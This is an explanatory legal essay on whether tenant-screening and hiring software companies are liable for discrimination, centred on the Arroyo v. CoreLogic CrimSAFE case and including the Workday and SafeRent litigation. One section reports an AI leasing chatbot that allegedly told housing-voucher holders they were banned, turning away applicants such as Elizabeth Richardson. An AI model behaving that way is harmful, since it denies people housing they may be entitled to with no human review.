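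The record was a single charge from July 2014, when Mikhail Arroyo was 20. An earlier ruling in the case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2020), describes it as retail theft of the lowest grade in Pennsylvania, below a misdemeanour. It was a first offence involving goods worth less than $150, and no court had convicted him. His mother did not learn about the charge until December 2016, when WinnResidential told her. She sent his medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which confirmed in April 2017 that the charge no longer stood.

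The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit group, had helped Carmen Arroyo file a complaint against WinnResidential with the state's human rights commission, asking for an exception because of her son's disability. WinnResidential answered that it trusted CoreLogic's reports. It also claimed not to be "privy to the exact details" of refusals, although its executives were. The commission held a hearing on 13 June 2017, and WinnResidential accepted the application ten days later, after Mikhail Arroyo had spent almost 14 more months in the nursing home. It then settled for $50,000 and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law.

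### How WinnResidential set the filter

A landlord sets up CrimSAFE by filling in a grid. It has 36 rows, one for each type of offence, and four columns, for felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. In each box, the landlord enters a number of years, up to 99 for convictions and up to 7 for charges. CrimSAFE flags an applicant who has a record newer than the limit in the matching box.

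WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to flag any theft charge from the past three years. Mikhail Arroyo's charge was 21 months old, so CrimSAFE flagged it. If WinnResidential had set the limit at one year for minor theft charges, he would have passed.

CoreLogic designed the grid and took its offence types from a list the FBI uses. It also sold a cheaper product, CrimCHECK, which listed every matching record. For the same applicants over one period, CrimCHECK reported a record for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%. CrimSAFE's filter therefore helped many applicants with old or minor records, who would otherwise have had to rely on a leasing agent to overlook those records.

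The timing of the application was unlucky. On 4 April 2016 HUD warned landlords that arrests without convictions could not justify refusing people. CoreLogic emailed its customers a summary on 15 April and advised them to review their criteria with their lawyers. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that the company would discuss it with its legal department, and the company changed its CrimSAFE settings in May and July. CoreLogic had told customers that it was reviewing its own products too, but a CoreLogic manager who testified in 2019 knew of no resulting changes to CrimSAFE.

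### Two rulings by the same judge

In April 2018, Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic, but not WinnResidential, claiming that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and African American applicants. In 2020, both sides asked Judge Vanessa Bryant for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can give only if no reasonable factfinder could decide the other way. She denied both requests on the disparate impact claim.

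The plaintiffs relied on national and state figures showing, for example, that African Americans were more than four times as likely as white people to have been in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. CoreLogic objected that these figures did not describe the people who applied to its customers' buildings. But it did not record applicants' race, and Bryant wrote that defendants cannot protect themselves from disparate impact claims by failing to keep such records. She left the dispute over the figures for the trial.

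Bryant was also receptive to the argument that CoreLogic had helped cause the refusal. Landlords could choose only from CoreLogic's categories, some of which were so broad that a landlord could not screen out vandals without also screening out people who had damaged property in traffic accidents. Leasing staff who saw only whether CrimSAFE had found a record could not weigh a dismissed charge differently from a conviction for assault. Bryant wrote that CoreLogic and WinnResidential had acted "hand-in-glove", and that companies cannot escape liability by "sharing decision making". A factfinder could reasonably conclude, but did not have to, that CoreLogic was one proximate cause of the refusal, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for legal liability.

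Bryant heard the case without a jury and ruled for CoreLogic on the discrimination claims in July 2023. In 2020 the two sides had disagreed about whether anyone at WinnResidential could see the full records. The trial evidence showed that every new CrimSAFE user can see them unless the landlord unticks a box. WinnResidential had unticked it for building staff because its executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions.

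Bryant found that the landlord controlled who received the reports, which records mattered, how to review them and whether to accept the applicant. She considered CoreLogic's connection to the refusal "tenuous" and concluded that the FHA did not apply to the company.

Her treatment of the marketing is less convincing. She accepted that some of CoreLogic's advertising suggested that CrimSAFE made the decision, but said that much of this material was older and conflicted with later material. Yet in August 2015, eight months before the refusal, CoreLogic promised in a proposal that CrimSAFE would deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision" to a landlord's staff. Still, WinnResidential managed more than 120,000 apartments and had signed a contract that made it solely responsible for using the reports lawfully, so it probably knew the decision was its own. One of its regional managers testified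 that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified, but Bryant did not believe him, partly because he remembered so little.

### The Second Circuit's argument

On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit also ruled for CoreLogic on discrimination, but for a different reason. Judge Menashi's opinion for the three-judge panel makes an argument with four premises:

1. The FHA makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or national origin. These words concern the result of someone's conduct and do not exclude any class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable.
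2. At the first step of the disparate impact test, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's practice was the proximate cause of the harm. It is not enough that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Under *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), there must be a "direct relation" between the two, which the Second Circuit took to mean that the harm must come at the first step after the conduct.
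3. WinnResidential chose the settings, who could see the full records, what message appeared with a result, whether a result led to further investigation, and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic had told it to apply its own policies.
4. These choices came between CoreLogic's supply of CrimSAFE and the refusal.

The court concluded that CoreLogic had not proximately caused the refusal.

The first premise corrects Bryant, who had asked whether the FHA applied to CoreLogic before considering the discrimination claim. The court found support in a 1988 amendment that allows landlords to refuse people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. Congress would not have needed that exception if the Act had never covered refusals based on criminal records.

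Because Arroyo lost on causation, the court did not decide whether refusing people over pending charges has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants, or whether a landlord could justify it. WinnResidential, whose choices had led to the refusal, was not a defendant, and the complaint it had settled was about disability. No court has therefore decided whether its criteria discriminated by race or national origin.

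The Second Circuit also treated proximate cause as a finding of fact, which it would overturn only for clear error. Another trial judge could therefore decide the question differently on different evidence, for example if a screening company had supplied the settings itself.

### Arroyo's four objections

Arroyo first argued that it was enough for CrimSAFE to have made housing "more difficult to obtain". The court replied that countless actions make housing harder to obtain, and that the FHA does not remedy all of them. That is a good reason to reject so broad a test. But CrimSAFE's effect was much narrower than a general influence on the housing market, since it flagged a particular applicant to the landlord deciding on his application.

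She also argued that CoreLogic could have left charges without convictions and older records out of the criteria. The court answered that federal law allows a screening company to report such charges for up to seven years, and that giving a landlord this information does not itself violate the FHA. Making the company liable for not withholding it would go far beyond the first step.

Bryant had read the law on reporting more narrowly in 2020. She noted that the FCRA does not prohibit reporting these records, but that the lack of a prohibition is not an endorsement of using them to refuse tenants. CoreLogic already made records available through CrimCHECK. On the CrimSAFE grid, it went further and asked landlords to enter the number of years for which they wanted to "decline an applicant". If the grid had lacked a column for minor charges, CrimSAFE would not have flagged Mikhail Arroyo. CoreLogic's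 design was therefore a cause in the everyday sense, though the Second Circuit required a closer connection.

Arroyo's third objection was that CoreLogic gave results to building staff while denying them the records. The court said this was factually wrong, because CrimSAFE showed users everything by default and WinnResidential had changed the setting. It also noted that the leasing agent had not followed the instruction to verify the records. But she could not have checked records she couldn't see. CoreLogic knew about this arrangement, because its proposal to WinnResidential had described it as an option for customers who wanted their "rental decisions automated". WinnResidential chose to hide the records, and CoreLogic sold it a product that could still give staff a result with the records hidden.

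Finally, Arroyo relied on the "cat's paw" theory from *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). There, a biased supervisor made false complaints about an employee, and a more senior manager believed them and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias, even though someone else had made the decision. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic was in the supervisor's position.

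The Second Circuit replied that the theory applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information, and the screening policies were WinnResidential's. This is the court's most persuasive answer because, although WinnResidential said it trusted CoreLogic's results, it had chosen the three-year limit on theft charges itself.

### Where to start counting

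In *Miami*, the city claimed that discriminatory mortgage lending had led to foreclosures, which reduced property values and cost it tax revenue. The Supreme Court had to consider how far from the original discrimination someone could be and still sue. Mikhail Arroyo was the applicant WinnResidential refused, so he was not a distant victim. His case raised the question of which companies had caused the refusal, and a harm can have more than one proximate cause.

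The number of steps also depends on which of CoreLogic's actions comes first.

| CoreLogic's conduct | What WinnResidential still had to decide |
|---|---|
| Supplying CrimSAFE (the court's starting point) | The settings; who saw the records; the message; whether to investigate; whether to accept him |
| Sending the result on 26 April 2016 | Whether to investigate; whether to accept him |

If the steps are counted from the screening result, most of the choices the court relied on had already been made, and the refusal came the same day. Bryant noted in 2020 that a federal judge in Illinois had stopped counting steps because the count was too easy to manipulate.

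The federal government supported Arroyo's appeal. The *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which the U.S. Department of Justice and HUD filed in November 2023, compared screening companies with insurers. A buyer who cannot get home insurance cannot get a mortgage, and so cannot buy the home. Courts have held that an insurer can therefore violate the FHA, even though the lender could drop its insurance requirement. The government argued that a favourable background check has likewise become a condition of renting many apartments.

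The Second Circuit cited several of these insurance cases to show that the Act covers more than landlords, but it did not explain why an insurer's refusal is direct enough when CoreLogic's screening result was not. One possible difference is that an insurer rejects applicants under its own rules, while CoreLogic applied WinnResidential's. That distinction works for a record filter, but a company that sells tenant scores would have a harder time relying on it.

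The government agreed that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, but did not think it was decisive. It wanted the trial court to look at how landlords used CrimSAFE, including how often they departed from its results. In 2018 CrimSAFE found disqualifying records in 762 searches for WinnResidential, covering 2.2% of applicants. Neither court reported how many of these people WinnResidential accepted anyway. If it had refused 740 of them, the Second Circuit's reasoning would still apply, because WinnResidential would have had the power to accept every one. But in practice, CrimSAFE's result would almost always have decided the application.

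The government's approach has its own problem, because a company's liability would depend partly on its customers' habits. The same software could be lawful or unlawful depending on how carefully landlords used it. A screening company may not know which customers are careless, though CoreLogic had some idea about WinnResidential. The two companies met every quarter to review screening data. In a summary from January 2019, CoreLogic wrote that if WinnResidential was having "issues with criminal element at the properties", it could "possibly increase" its settings, and listed those settings.

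That is close to advising on the rule itself. Bryant included the summary in her findings of fact but did not discuss it when she concluded that CoreLogic had no significant input into landlords' settings. The summary came almost three years after Mikhail Arroyo was refused, so it could not have caused the refusal, but similar advice given before a refusal would help a future plaintiff.

The government also pointed out an argument that the plaintiffs seem to have abandoned. The FHA separately prohibits discrimination in providing "services" connected with a rental, and the government thought tenant screening probably counts as one. A plaintiff relying on that provision might not have to show that the screening company made a home unavailable. The Second Circuit did not rule on this argument. A screening company would probably reply that it serves the landlord, not the applicant.

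### Why the advocacy group could not sue

The Second Circuit also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Center said that CrimSAFE had frustrated its mission of equal access to housing and had made it spend money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and changing its training.

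Fair housing groups had long relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let a housing counselling group sue an apartment owner for giving it false information. The Court narrowed that precedent in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that medical associations could not sue over the rules for an abortion drug merely because they had spent money opposing those rules. The Second Circuit thought the Center was in the same position as the medical associations.

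The court described the Center's work as advocacy and information, in contrast to the counselling in *Havens*. That distinction is weak, since the Center had helped Arroyo with her complaint and her request for her son's file. The cases differ more clearly in how the harm came about. The owner in *Havens* had interfered with the group's counselling by giving the group itself false information, whereas CoreLogic had done nothing comparable to the Center.

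Five months after the oral argument, the Center had asked to drop its claims, which would have avoided a ruling on its standing. The court refused because a dismissal so late would not save resources. The Center was the only plaintiff that could represent African American applicants, as the Arroyos are Hispanic, so that part of the case ended without a decision on whether CrimSAFE discriminated against African American applicants.

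The ruling makes private enforcement harder in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, the states the Second Circuit covers. A group cannot sue over a screening product in federal court merely because it spent money opposing it. It can still help an applicant sue, if it can find one who was refused and is willing to litigate for years, as Arroyo's claim took almost eight.

### The file she never received

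Arroyo also sued over CoreLogic's failure to send her Mikhail's file. She first asked for it the day after the refusal. In June 2016 she returned CoreLogic's form, incomplete, with a copy of her certificate of conservatorship, which stated that it was invalid without the court's impressed seal. The seal was not legible on the copy, though a patch of pen or pencil shading showed the outlines of letters, perhaps because someone had tried to make the seal visible.

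CoreLogic wrote to the nursing home instead of to her, and the letter came back. In September CoreLogic told her that it needed a power of attorney, which her son could not legally give because of his injury. It corrected this in November and asked for a certificate with a visible seal. She sent another copy the next day, again without a visible seal, and did not return CoreLogic's next three calls.

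Bryant held that CoreLogic had wilfully violated the FCRA by setting a condition that Arroyo could not meet. She awarded $4,000, including $3,000 in punitive damages, plus legal fees. The Second Circuit reversed this too. Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic told her what it needed, so she could not show that the earlier, impossible demand was why she never got the file.

The reasoning is sound on the evidence, but it gives companies little incentive to get their first instructions right. CoreLogic demanded a document that could not exist for four and a half months. The delay may have mattered, because the Second Circuit accepted that the file would have let Arroyo get the charge dismissed sooner.

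### The same company in Massachusetts

Bryant ruled on CrimSAFE and Judge Kelley on the SafeRent Score in the same month, but the two cases differed in several ways.

| | Connecticut | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Product | CrimSAFE, a record filter | SafeRent Score, a tenant score |
| Who set the rule | WinnResidential, within CoreLogic's grid | SafeRent wrote the formula; landlords chose the cut-off |
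| What the landlord could learn | The full record, unless it turned this off | The score, but not how SafeRent weighed the facts |
| Stage | Judgment after a trial, upheld on appeal | Motion to dismiss, then a settlement |
| Court whose ruling now matters most | Federal appeals court | Federal trial court |

The rulings differ in large part because they came at different stages. The Connecticut case had also survived a motion to dismiss, and in 2020 Bryant wrote about shared responsibility much as Kelley later did. Bryant changed her view after hearing the evidence. Kelley's ruling therefore does not show that the renters would have won a trial against SafeRent.

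The two courts agree that a company can violate the FHA without being the landlord. They might still disagree about tenant scores, because the Second Circuit gave several reasons for its ruling, and these lead to different results for a score.

Commentaries on the ruling emphasise different reasons for it. Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* summarises it as holding that CoreLogic is not liable because it did not make the housing decision. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026) stresses that CoreLogic only provided a report. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026) mentions that CrimSAFE identified the records using criteria the landlord chose.

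The Second Circuit said expressly that a defendant cannot escape liability just because it is not the housing provider, so Law360's summary is too broad. If the landlord's final decision is what matters, a company that sells scores would usually win too, since landlords can accept applicants below the cut-off.

If it matters more whose criteria led to the refusal, a score is much riskier for the screening company, because its formula ranks the applicants. The Second Circuit's reply to the "cat's paw" objection would then favour the applicant, since the policy did originate with the company.

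The National Fair Housing Alliance and five New York groups had proposed another test in a brief submitted with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, the form for requesting permission to file it. Under their test, a screening company makes housing unavailable at least when its recommendation or score is an obstacle for an applicant and the company also makes it harder for the landlord to review the applicant independently. They thought CrimSAFE met this test, but on the trial findings it did not, because landlords could read the records. The test better fits a score with a secret formula.

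The groups also worried that landlords would use screening products to disclaim responsibility, especially when companies promised legal protection. CoreLogic had advertised that CrimSAFE improved fair housing compliance and had given customers a certificate of compliance with the FHA, but its contracts left all legal compliance to the landlord.

Kelley's court is in Massachusetts, outside the Second Circuit, so the appeal ruling does not bind judges there. The ruling binds federal trial judges in New York, where a renter with a claim like Mary Louis's would have to argue that a score is different from a filter. The Second Circuit did not mention the SafeRent case.

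Law360's page on the Connecticut case lists no news after 23 February 2026, although the site might not have covered a rehearing request. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in the wider issue so far. According to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026), on 12 January it declined to review a Second Circuit ruling in a mortgage case that also concerned disparate impact and causation under the FHA.

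That appears to be *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant*. The lender had urged the Court to hear the case because the Justice Department had just removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. Geballe, Miller and Ramchandani (2025), in *Supplemental Brief for Respondents*, replied for the borrowers that those rules concerned a different statute. The Court's refusal to hear a case does not mean it agrees with the ruling below.

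Federal appeals courts also disagree about the "robust causality" that the Supreme Court called for in its 2015 disparate impact decision. The Second Circuit does not treat the phrase as a new rule, but it listed four other circuits that have suggested the phrase matters more. Renters in those circuits may face a stricter test when they try to show that a screening rule caused a racial disparity.

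## When the landlord leaves the decision to software

CoreLogic won in the Second Circuit because WinnResidential had kept control of the decision to refuse Mikhail Arroyo. Some landlords instead let software refuse people without anyone looking at the application. These landlords usually remain liable. The software company may also be liable, depending on what the landlord handed over and which law the applicant relies on.

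### Delegation and assistance

A landlord delegates a decision when it gives another party the power to settle an application. If it receives information or advice but settles the application itself, it is getting assistance. One test is whether the applicant would still be refused if nobody in the landlord's office looked at the screening result. If so, the landlord has delegated the decision. If the application would instead wait in a queue, a person still has to decide.

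Landlords can use the same screening product for advice or to make the decision. A manager might read a tenant's score alongside the applicant's references, or a system might email a refusal to everyone below the cut-off.

Landlords also differ in how much judgement they give away. A landlord that uses CrimSAFE to flag recent theft charges hands over only the work of applying its own rule, as it might to a clerk. A landlord that relies on a secret formula also hands over the choice of what counts against an applicant.

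The hardest arrangement to classify is one in which staff click "decline" whenever the software recommends it, because the landlord has kept the power to decide but does not use it.

### Why the landlord remains liable

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and under its control. Under the rule of vicarious liability, a principal is normally liable for what its agents and employees do within the scope of their authority, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

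The Supreme Court applied the rule to housing in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). The Holleys, an interracial couple, tried to buy a house in California through Triad, an estate agency. They alleged that a Triad salesman had blocked the sale because of race. They sued him and Triad, and later David Meyer, Triad's president and only shareholder. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Meyer could be liable solely because he had the right to control the salesman.

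The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court said that the FHA does not mention vicarious liability and inferred that Congress wanted the ordinary rules to apply. Under those rules, the company is normally liable for its salesman's actions, but its owners and officers are not. The Court relied partly on deference to HUD, and courts no longer owe agencies such deference, but the inference from Congress's silence does not depend on it.

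The part of the ruling that helps renters is that a company cannot avoid liability by acting through someone else. The Court discussed an earlier case in which the owner of a rental property was liable for its manager's discrimination. The agent remains liable too, so a renter can sue both the company and its agent.

A program is not a legal person, so it cannot be the landlord's agent. Any agent would have to be the company that supplies the program, and many screening companies probably do not qualify because they sell a standard product to thousands of landlords. The Supreme Court has also held that a right to control someone does not by itself make them an agent.

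Leaving the decision to software gives a landlord little protection, because a landlord can be liable for its own policy without acting through an agent. A rule that refuses everyone who scores below 600 is the landlord's practice, no matter who calculates the score. A landlord can't defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that it never considered the particular applicant. In the Massachusetts case, according to Cohen Milstein, the court let Mary Louis's FHA claims proceed against Metropolitan as well as SafeRent, although Metropolitan had told her it could not override the result.

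Ignorance is a better defense for a landlord against a claim of intentional discrimination than against one of disparate impact. If the screening company secretly built a bias into its formula, a landlord who did not know about it did not intend to discriminate. To hold the landlord liable, the renter would have to show that the company was the landlord's agent, or rely on disparate impact instead.

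### Landlords sued over their own rules

Landlords were defending blanket rules in court well before the SafeRent case. The Fortune Society, a New York non-profit that helps people leaving prison, sued the owners of the Sand Castle, a 917-apartment complex in Queens, over a ban on tenants with criminal records. It alleged that the ban had an unlawful disparate impact by race and colour.

In its brief in *Fortune Society Inc. v. Sandcastle Towers Housing Development Fund Corp. et al.*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that landlords may consider criminal records, but that a ban runs a substantial risk of having a disparate impact if it ignores how old a conviction is, what the person did and how they have lived since. If a ban does have a disparate impact, the landlord must "prove with evidence" that it is necessary, and general worries about safety are not enough.

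In July 2019 the court refused to rule for the owners without a trial. They settled that October for $1,187,500, so no court decided whether the ban was unlawful. Relman Colfax, which represented the Fortune Society, describes the settlement as one of the largest over such a ban. The Fortune Society hoped the sum would deter other landlords. The owners have since sold the building.

The size of that payment makes it a poor guide to what other landlords can expect. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Secures Settlement Over Alleged Discriminatory Blanket Ban on Renting* (2023) describes a similar case at an Inglewood apartment complex, where the state said the screening policy had harmed Black renters. The property's management had to pay compensation, rewrite the policy and take fair housing training.

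The owners of the Sand Castle did not need software for their ban, but a landlord could create much the same rule in CrimSAFE by entering the maximum of 99 years in every conviction box. The software would make it harder for a leasing agent to quietly make an exception, and the landlord would be just as responsible for the rule.

A firm that screens tenants for landlords can also end up paying to settle a discrimination suit. *Housing Marketer Settles Nonprofit's Discrimination Suit* (Monterose, 2023) reports that iAfford NY, which screens applicants for affordable housing in New York, agreed to pay a non-profit $500,000 and to stop enforcing a ban on people with criminal backgrounds.

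In other industries, too, plaintiffs and regulators have mostly pursued the organisation that used the software. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, found 15 US enforcement actions and lawsuits over discriminatory algorithms. Most of those they describe target a user, such as an insurer or a lender. One is the federal case against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The few suppliers targeted include SafeRent and Workday, a human resources software company.

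### The leasing chatbot that refused vouchers

In *Open Communities v. Harbor Group*, the plaintiffs sued both a landlord and a software supplier. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing, a complex near Chicago that Harbor Group managed. An AI leasing agent on the company's website told her it would not accept her voucher.

She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing group. Open Communities (2024) says it spent months testing the chatbot's replies about vouchers at more than 100 Harbor Group properties. In September 2023, she and the group sued Harbor Group, PERQ, which supplied the chatbot, and several related companies. In an earlier statement, Open Communities alleged that the chatbot detected people with vouchers and told them about a blanket ban.

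As in the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs had to argue racial discrimination under the FHA. They said that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black (The Daily Northwestern, 2023). That is strong evidence that a ban on vouchers falls mostly on Black renters, though a court would probably also have wanted to know who enquired about Harbor Group's apartments.

The parties settled in January 2024, about four months after the suit began. Evanston Now, a local news site, describes separate promises by each defendant:

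| Party | Undertaking |
|---|---|
| Harbor Group | Not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income; to report voucher applications and refusals in eight states to Open Communities for two years |
| PERQ | Not to provide any client with a chatbot that violates the FHA by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants |
| Open Communities | To help both companies write the chatbot's answers about vouchers, and to provide fair housing training |

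The companies kept the payment confidential and admitted no wrongdoing. The word "solely" lets Harbor Group refuse a voucher holder for another reason, such as a low credit score. PERQ's promise covers all its clients, so it may affect more buildings than Harbor Group's. But PERQ's promise covers only replies that violate the FHA, and PERQ could argue that refusing vouchers does not violate the FHA where voucher holders are not mostly from one racial group.

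It is unclear whether PERQ would have lost in court. If Harbor Group had banned vouchers and the chatbot only repeated the ban, PERQ could argue, as CoreLogic did, that the decision was its client's. But unlike CoreLogic's product, PERQ's delivered the refusal itself. Nobody at Harbor Group had to read the chatbot's answer or make a decision before Richardson gave up on the apartment, so staff who never saw the conversation could not correct a wrong answer.

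Another software company settled a voucher case in December 2023. *DC AG, Civil Rights Group Settle Voucher Bias Claims* (Monterose, 2023) reports that Entrata, which makes property management software, joined two management companies, a developer and a building owner in paying $235,000 after the Attorney General of the District of Columbia and a civil rights group accused them of refusing to rent to people with vouchers.

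### Workday and the "any agent" wording

The most developed argument for holding a software supplier liable comes from employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

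Federal employment law forbids discrimination only by certain parties, including employers and employment agencies, so Mobley had to show that Workday was one of them. Title VII, which covers race and sex, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as an agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On her reading, a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally carry out, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley, the plaintiff, had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. It made no difference that software did the rejecting, because agency depends on which function the employer delegates, not on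 how the agent performs it.

Lin excluded ordinary tools. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly took part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

She also described a hypothetical case in which a supplier knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who use it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against those employers would fail unless they knew. Without her reading of the law, which covers the supplier, the applicants could sue no one for intentional discrimination.

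Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin held that the argument came too late because Workday first raised it at the hearing. She also rejected it on the merits, relying on appeals courts in other parts of the country. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind her, had rejected liability for individual supervisors but had not considered whether outside companies could be liable.

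The ruling only partly favored Mobley. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

### What the Fair Housing Act has instead

The FHA has no equivalent of the "any agent" definition, but renters have less need of one. The Second Circuit and Judge Kelley in Massachusetts both held that the FHA's ban on making housing unavailable is not limited to landlords. A renter can therefore sue a screening company without proving that it is the landlord's agent.

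| | Employment laws in the Workday case | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can violate the law | Employers and employment agencies | Anyone who makes housing unavailable because of a protected trait |
| Agents | "Any agent of" an employer counts as an employer | No wording on vicarious liability; ordinary agency rules apply |
| Main obstacle to suing the supplier | Proving that the employer delegated a function such as rejecting applicants | Proving that the supplier's conduct was the proximate cause of the refusal |

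Lin's hypothetical would therefore have a different result in housing. If a screening company deliberately marked down graduates of historically Black colleges, a refused renter could sue it directly under the FHA. The company would probably reply that the landlord was free to accept her anyway.

Lin's question could still help renters here. A landlord that has handed over the job of refusing people makes no decision of its own between the score and the refusal, which brings the screening company closer to the harm. The Second Circuit rejected the argument that WinnResidential was a mere conduit for CoreLogic, but it relied on evidence that WinnResidential wrote the policy.

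### The Workday case since 2025

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020. At this early stage Lin required only plausible allegations, and the order only let the plaintiffs notify others.

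Workday told the court that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that software can take part in a decision even if it could never reject anyone by itself. She found that all the applicants shared the question of whether the software disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gave to the result.

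Strydom (2026) notes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the order still excludes from the collective applicants screened only on criteria the employer chose. A record filter such as CrimSAFE, which applies the landlord's limits, looks more like the software used to screen those applicants than like Candidate Skills Match.

In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She also held that California law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday said the claims were false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

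More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and opposed a separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine the agency question job by job. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

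Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not contain it. The plaintiffs had asked for the employers' applicant data, but the court refused to make Workday hand it over because it is in customer accounts that Workday may not freely access. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are privileged, so the company can keep them from the plaintiffs. Strydom sensibly concludes that employers cannot count on a supplier's tests to defend their own decisions, and the same applies to landlords.

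### Whether anyone looks behind the result

Just over a third of landlords in TechEquity's surveys said they followed the software's recommendations without further review. The true share could well be higher, because a landlord who glances at a file before agreeing with the software may count that as a review.

A second look changed the outcome for some of the applicants whose cases reached court, including Monica Douglas, Kevin Kelly and Mikhail Arroyo. But Douglas and Arroyo had help from housing groups, which most applicants lack. Three people are too few to estimate how often a second look helps, and they are unusual because they pursued their cases.

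Workday offers a comparison that seems to point the other way, but it is weak evidence that the software makes no difference. The plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If 200 people apply for one job, 199 of them will be rejected or hear nothing whether or not software ranks them. Comparing how often similar applicants got interviews from each group of employers would be more informative.

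The CrimSAFE figures from WinnResidential suggest that landlords may refuse only a small share of applicants, so rental data could give a clearer answer. A landlord that logs each recommendation and each final decision can easily count its overrides.

Suppose a landlord's staff handled 400 recommendations to refuse applicants last year and followed every one. If they had read the files and disagreed with the software just 2% of the time, the chance of no overrides would be 0.98^400, or about 1 in 3,200. It is much more likely that they were not exercising judgement, or had been told not to. For a landlord with only ten recommendations, the chance would be 82%, so the lack of overrides would be little evidence that staff weren't exercising judgement.

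A landlord can't tell whether its overrides were good decisions just by counting them. It would need to track the tenants it accepted against the software's advice and see how many paid their rent.

### Three landlords

Suppose a landlord's system emails a refusal to anyone with a tenant score below 600, and nobody in the office sees these applications. The landlord is liable if this policy fails the disparate impact test, and may have trouble at the third step, because a renter can propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as having someone read the file before refusing her.

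The screening company is more exposed to liability here than CoreLogic was, because no one at the landlord's office makes a decision after the company issues the score. Its best defence is that the landlord chose the cut-off and switched on the automatic emails. It would have a stronger defence if its product were a filter that applied the landlord's own rule, since its role would then resemble that of the maker of Lin's spreadsheet.

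If the landlord has staff who must click "accept" or "decline", but they followed all 400 recommendations last year, the landlord's position hardly changes, because in practice it still refuses everyone below 600. For the screening company, the result could depend on the court. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, the staff's power to accept an applicant helps the company even if they never use it. Under Lin's approach in the Workday case, that power would matter less, because a supplier can take part in a decision that someone else formally makes.

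What the staff could see would also matter, because their approval is a formality if the landlord hides the file from them, as WinnResidential did.

The third landlord gives a trained reviewer the full file, including the records, the references and any voucher, and the authority to accept the applicant. Here the software assists the reviewer's decision, and a refused applicant would find it hard to blame the screening company's score. At 15 minutes a file, 400 reviews a year would take about 100 hours.

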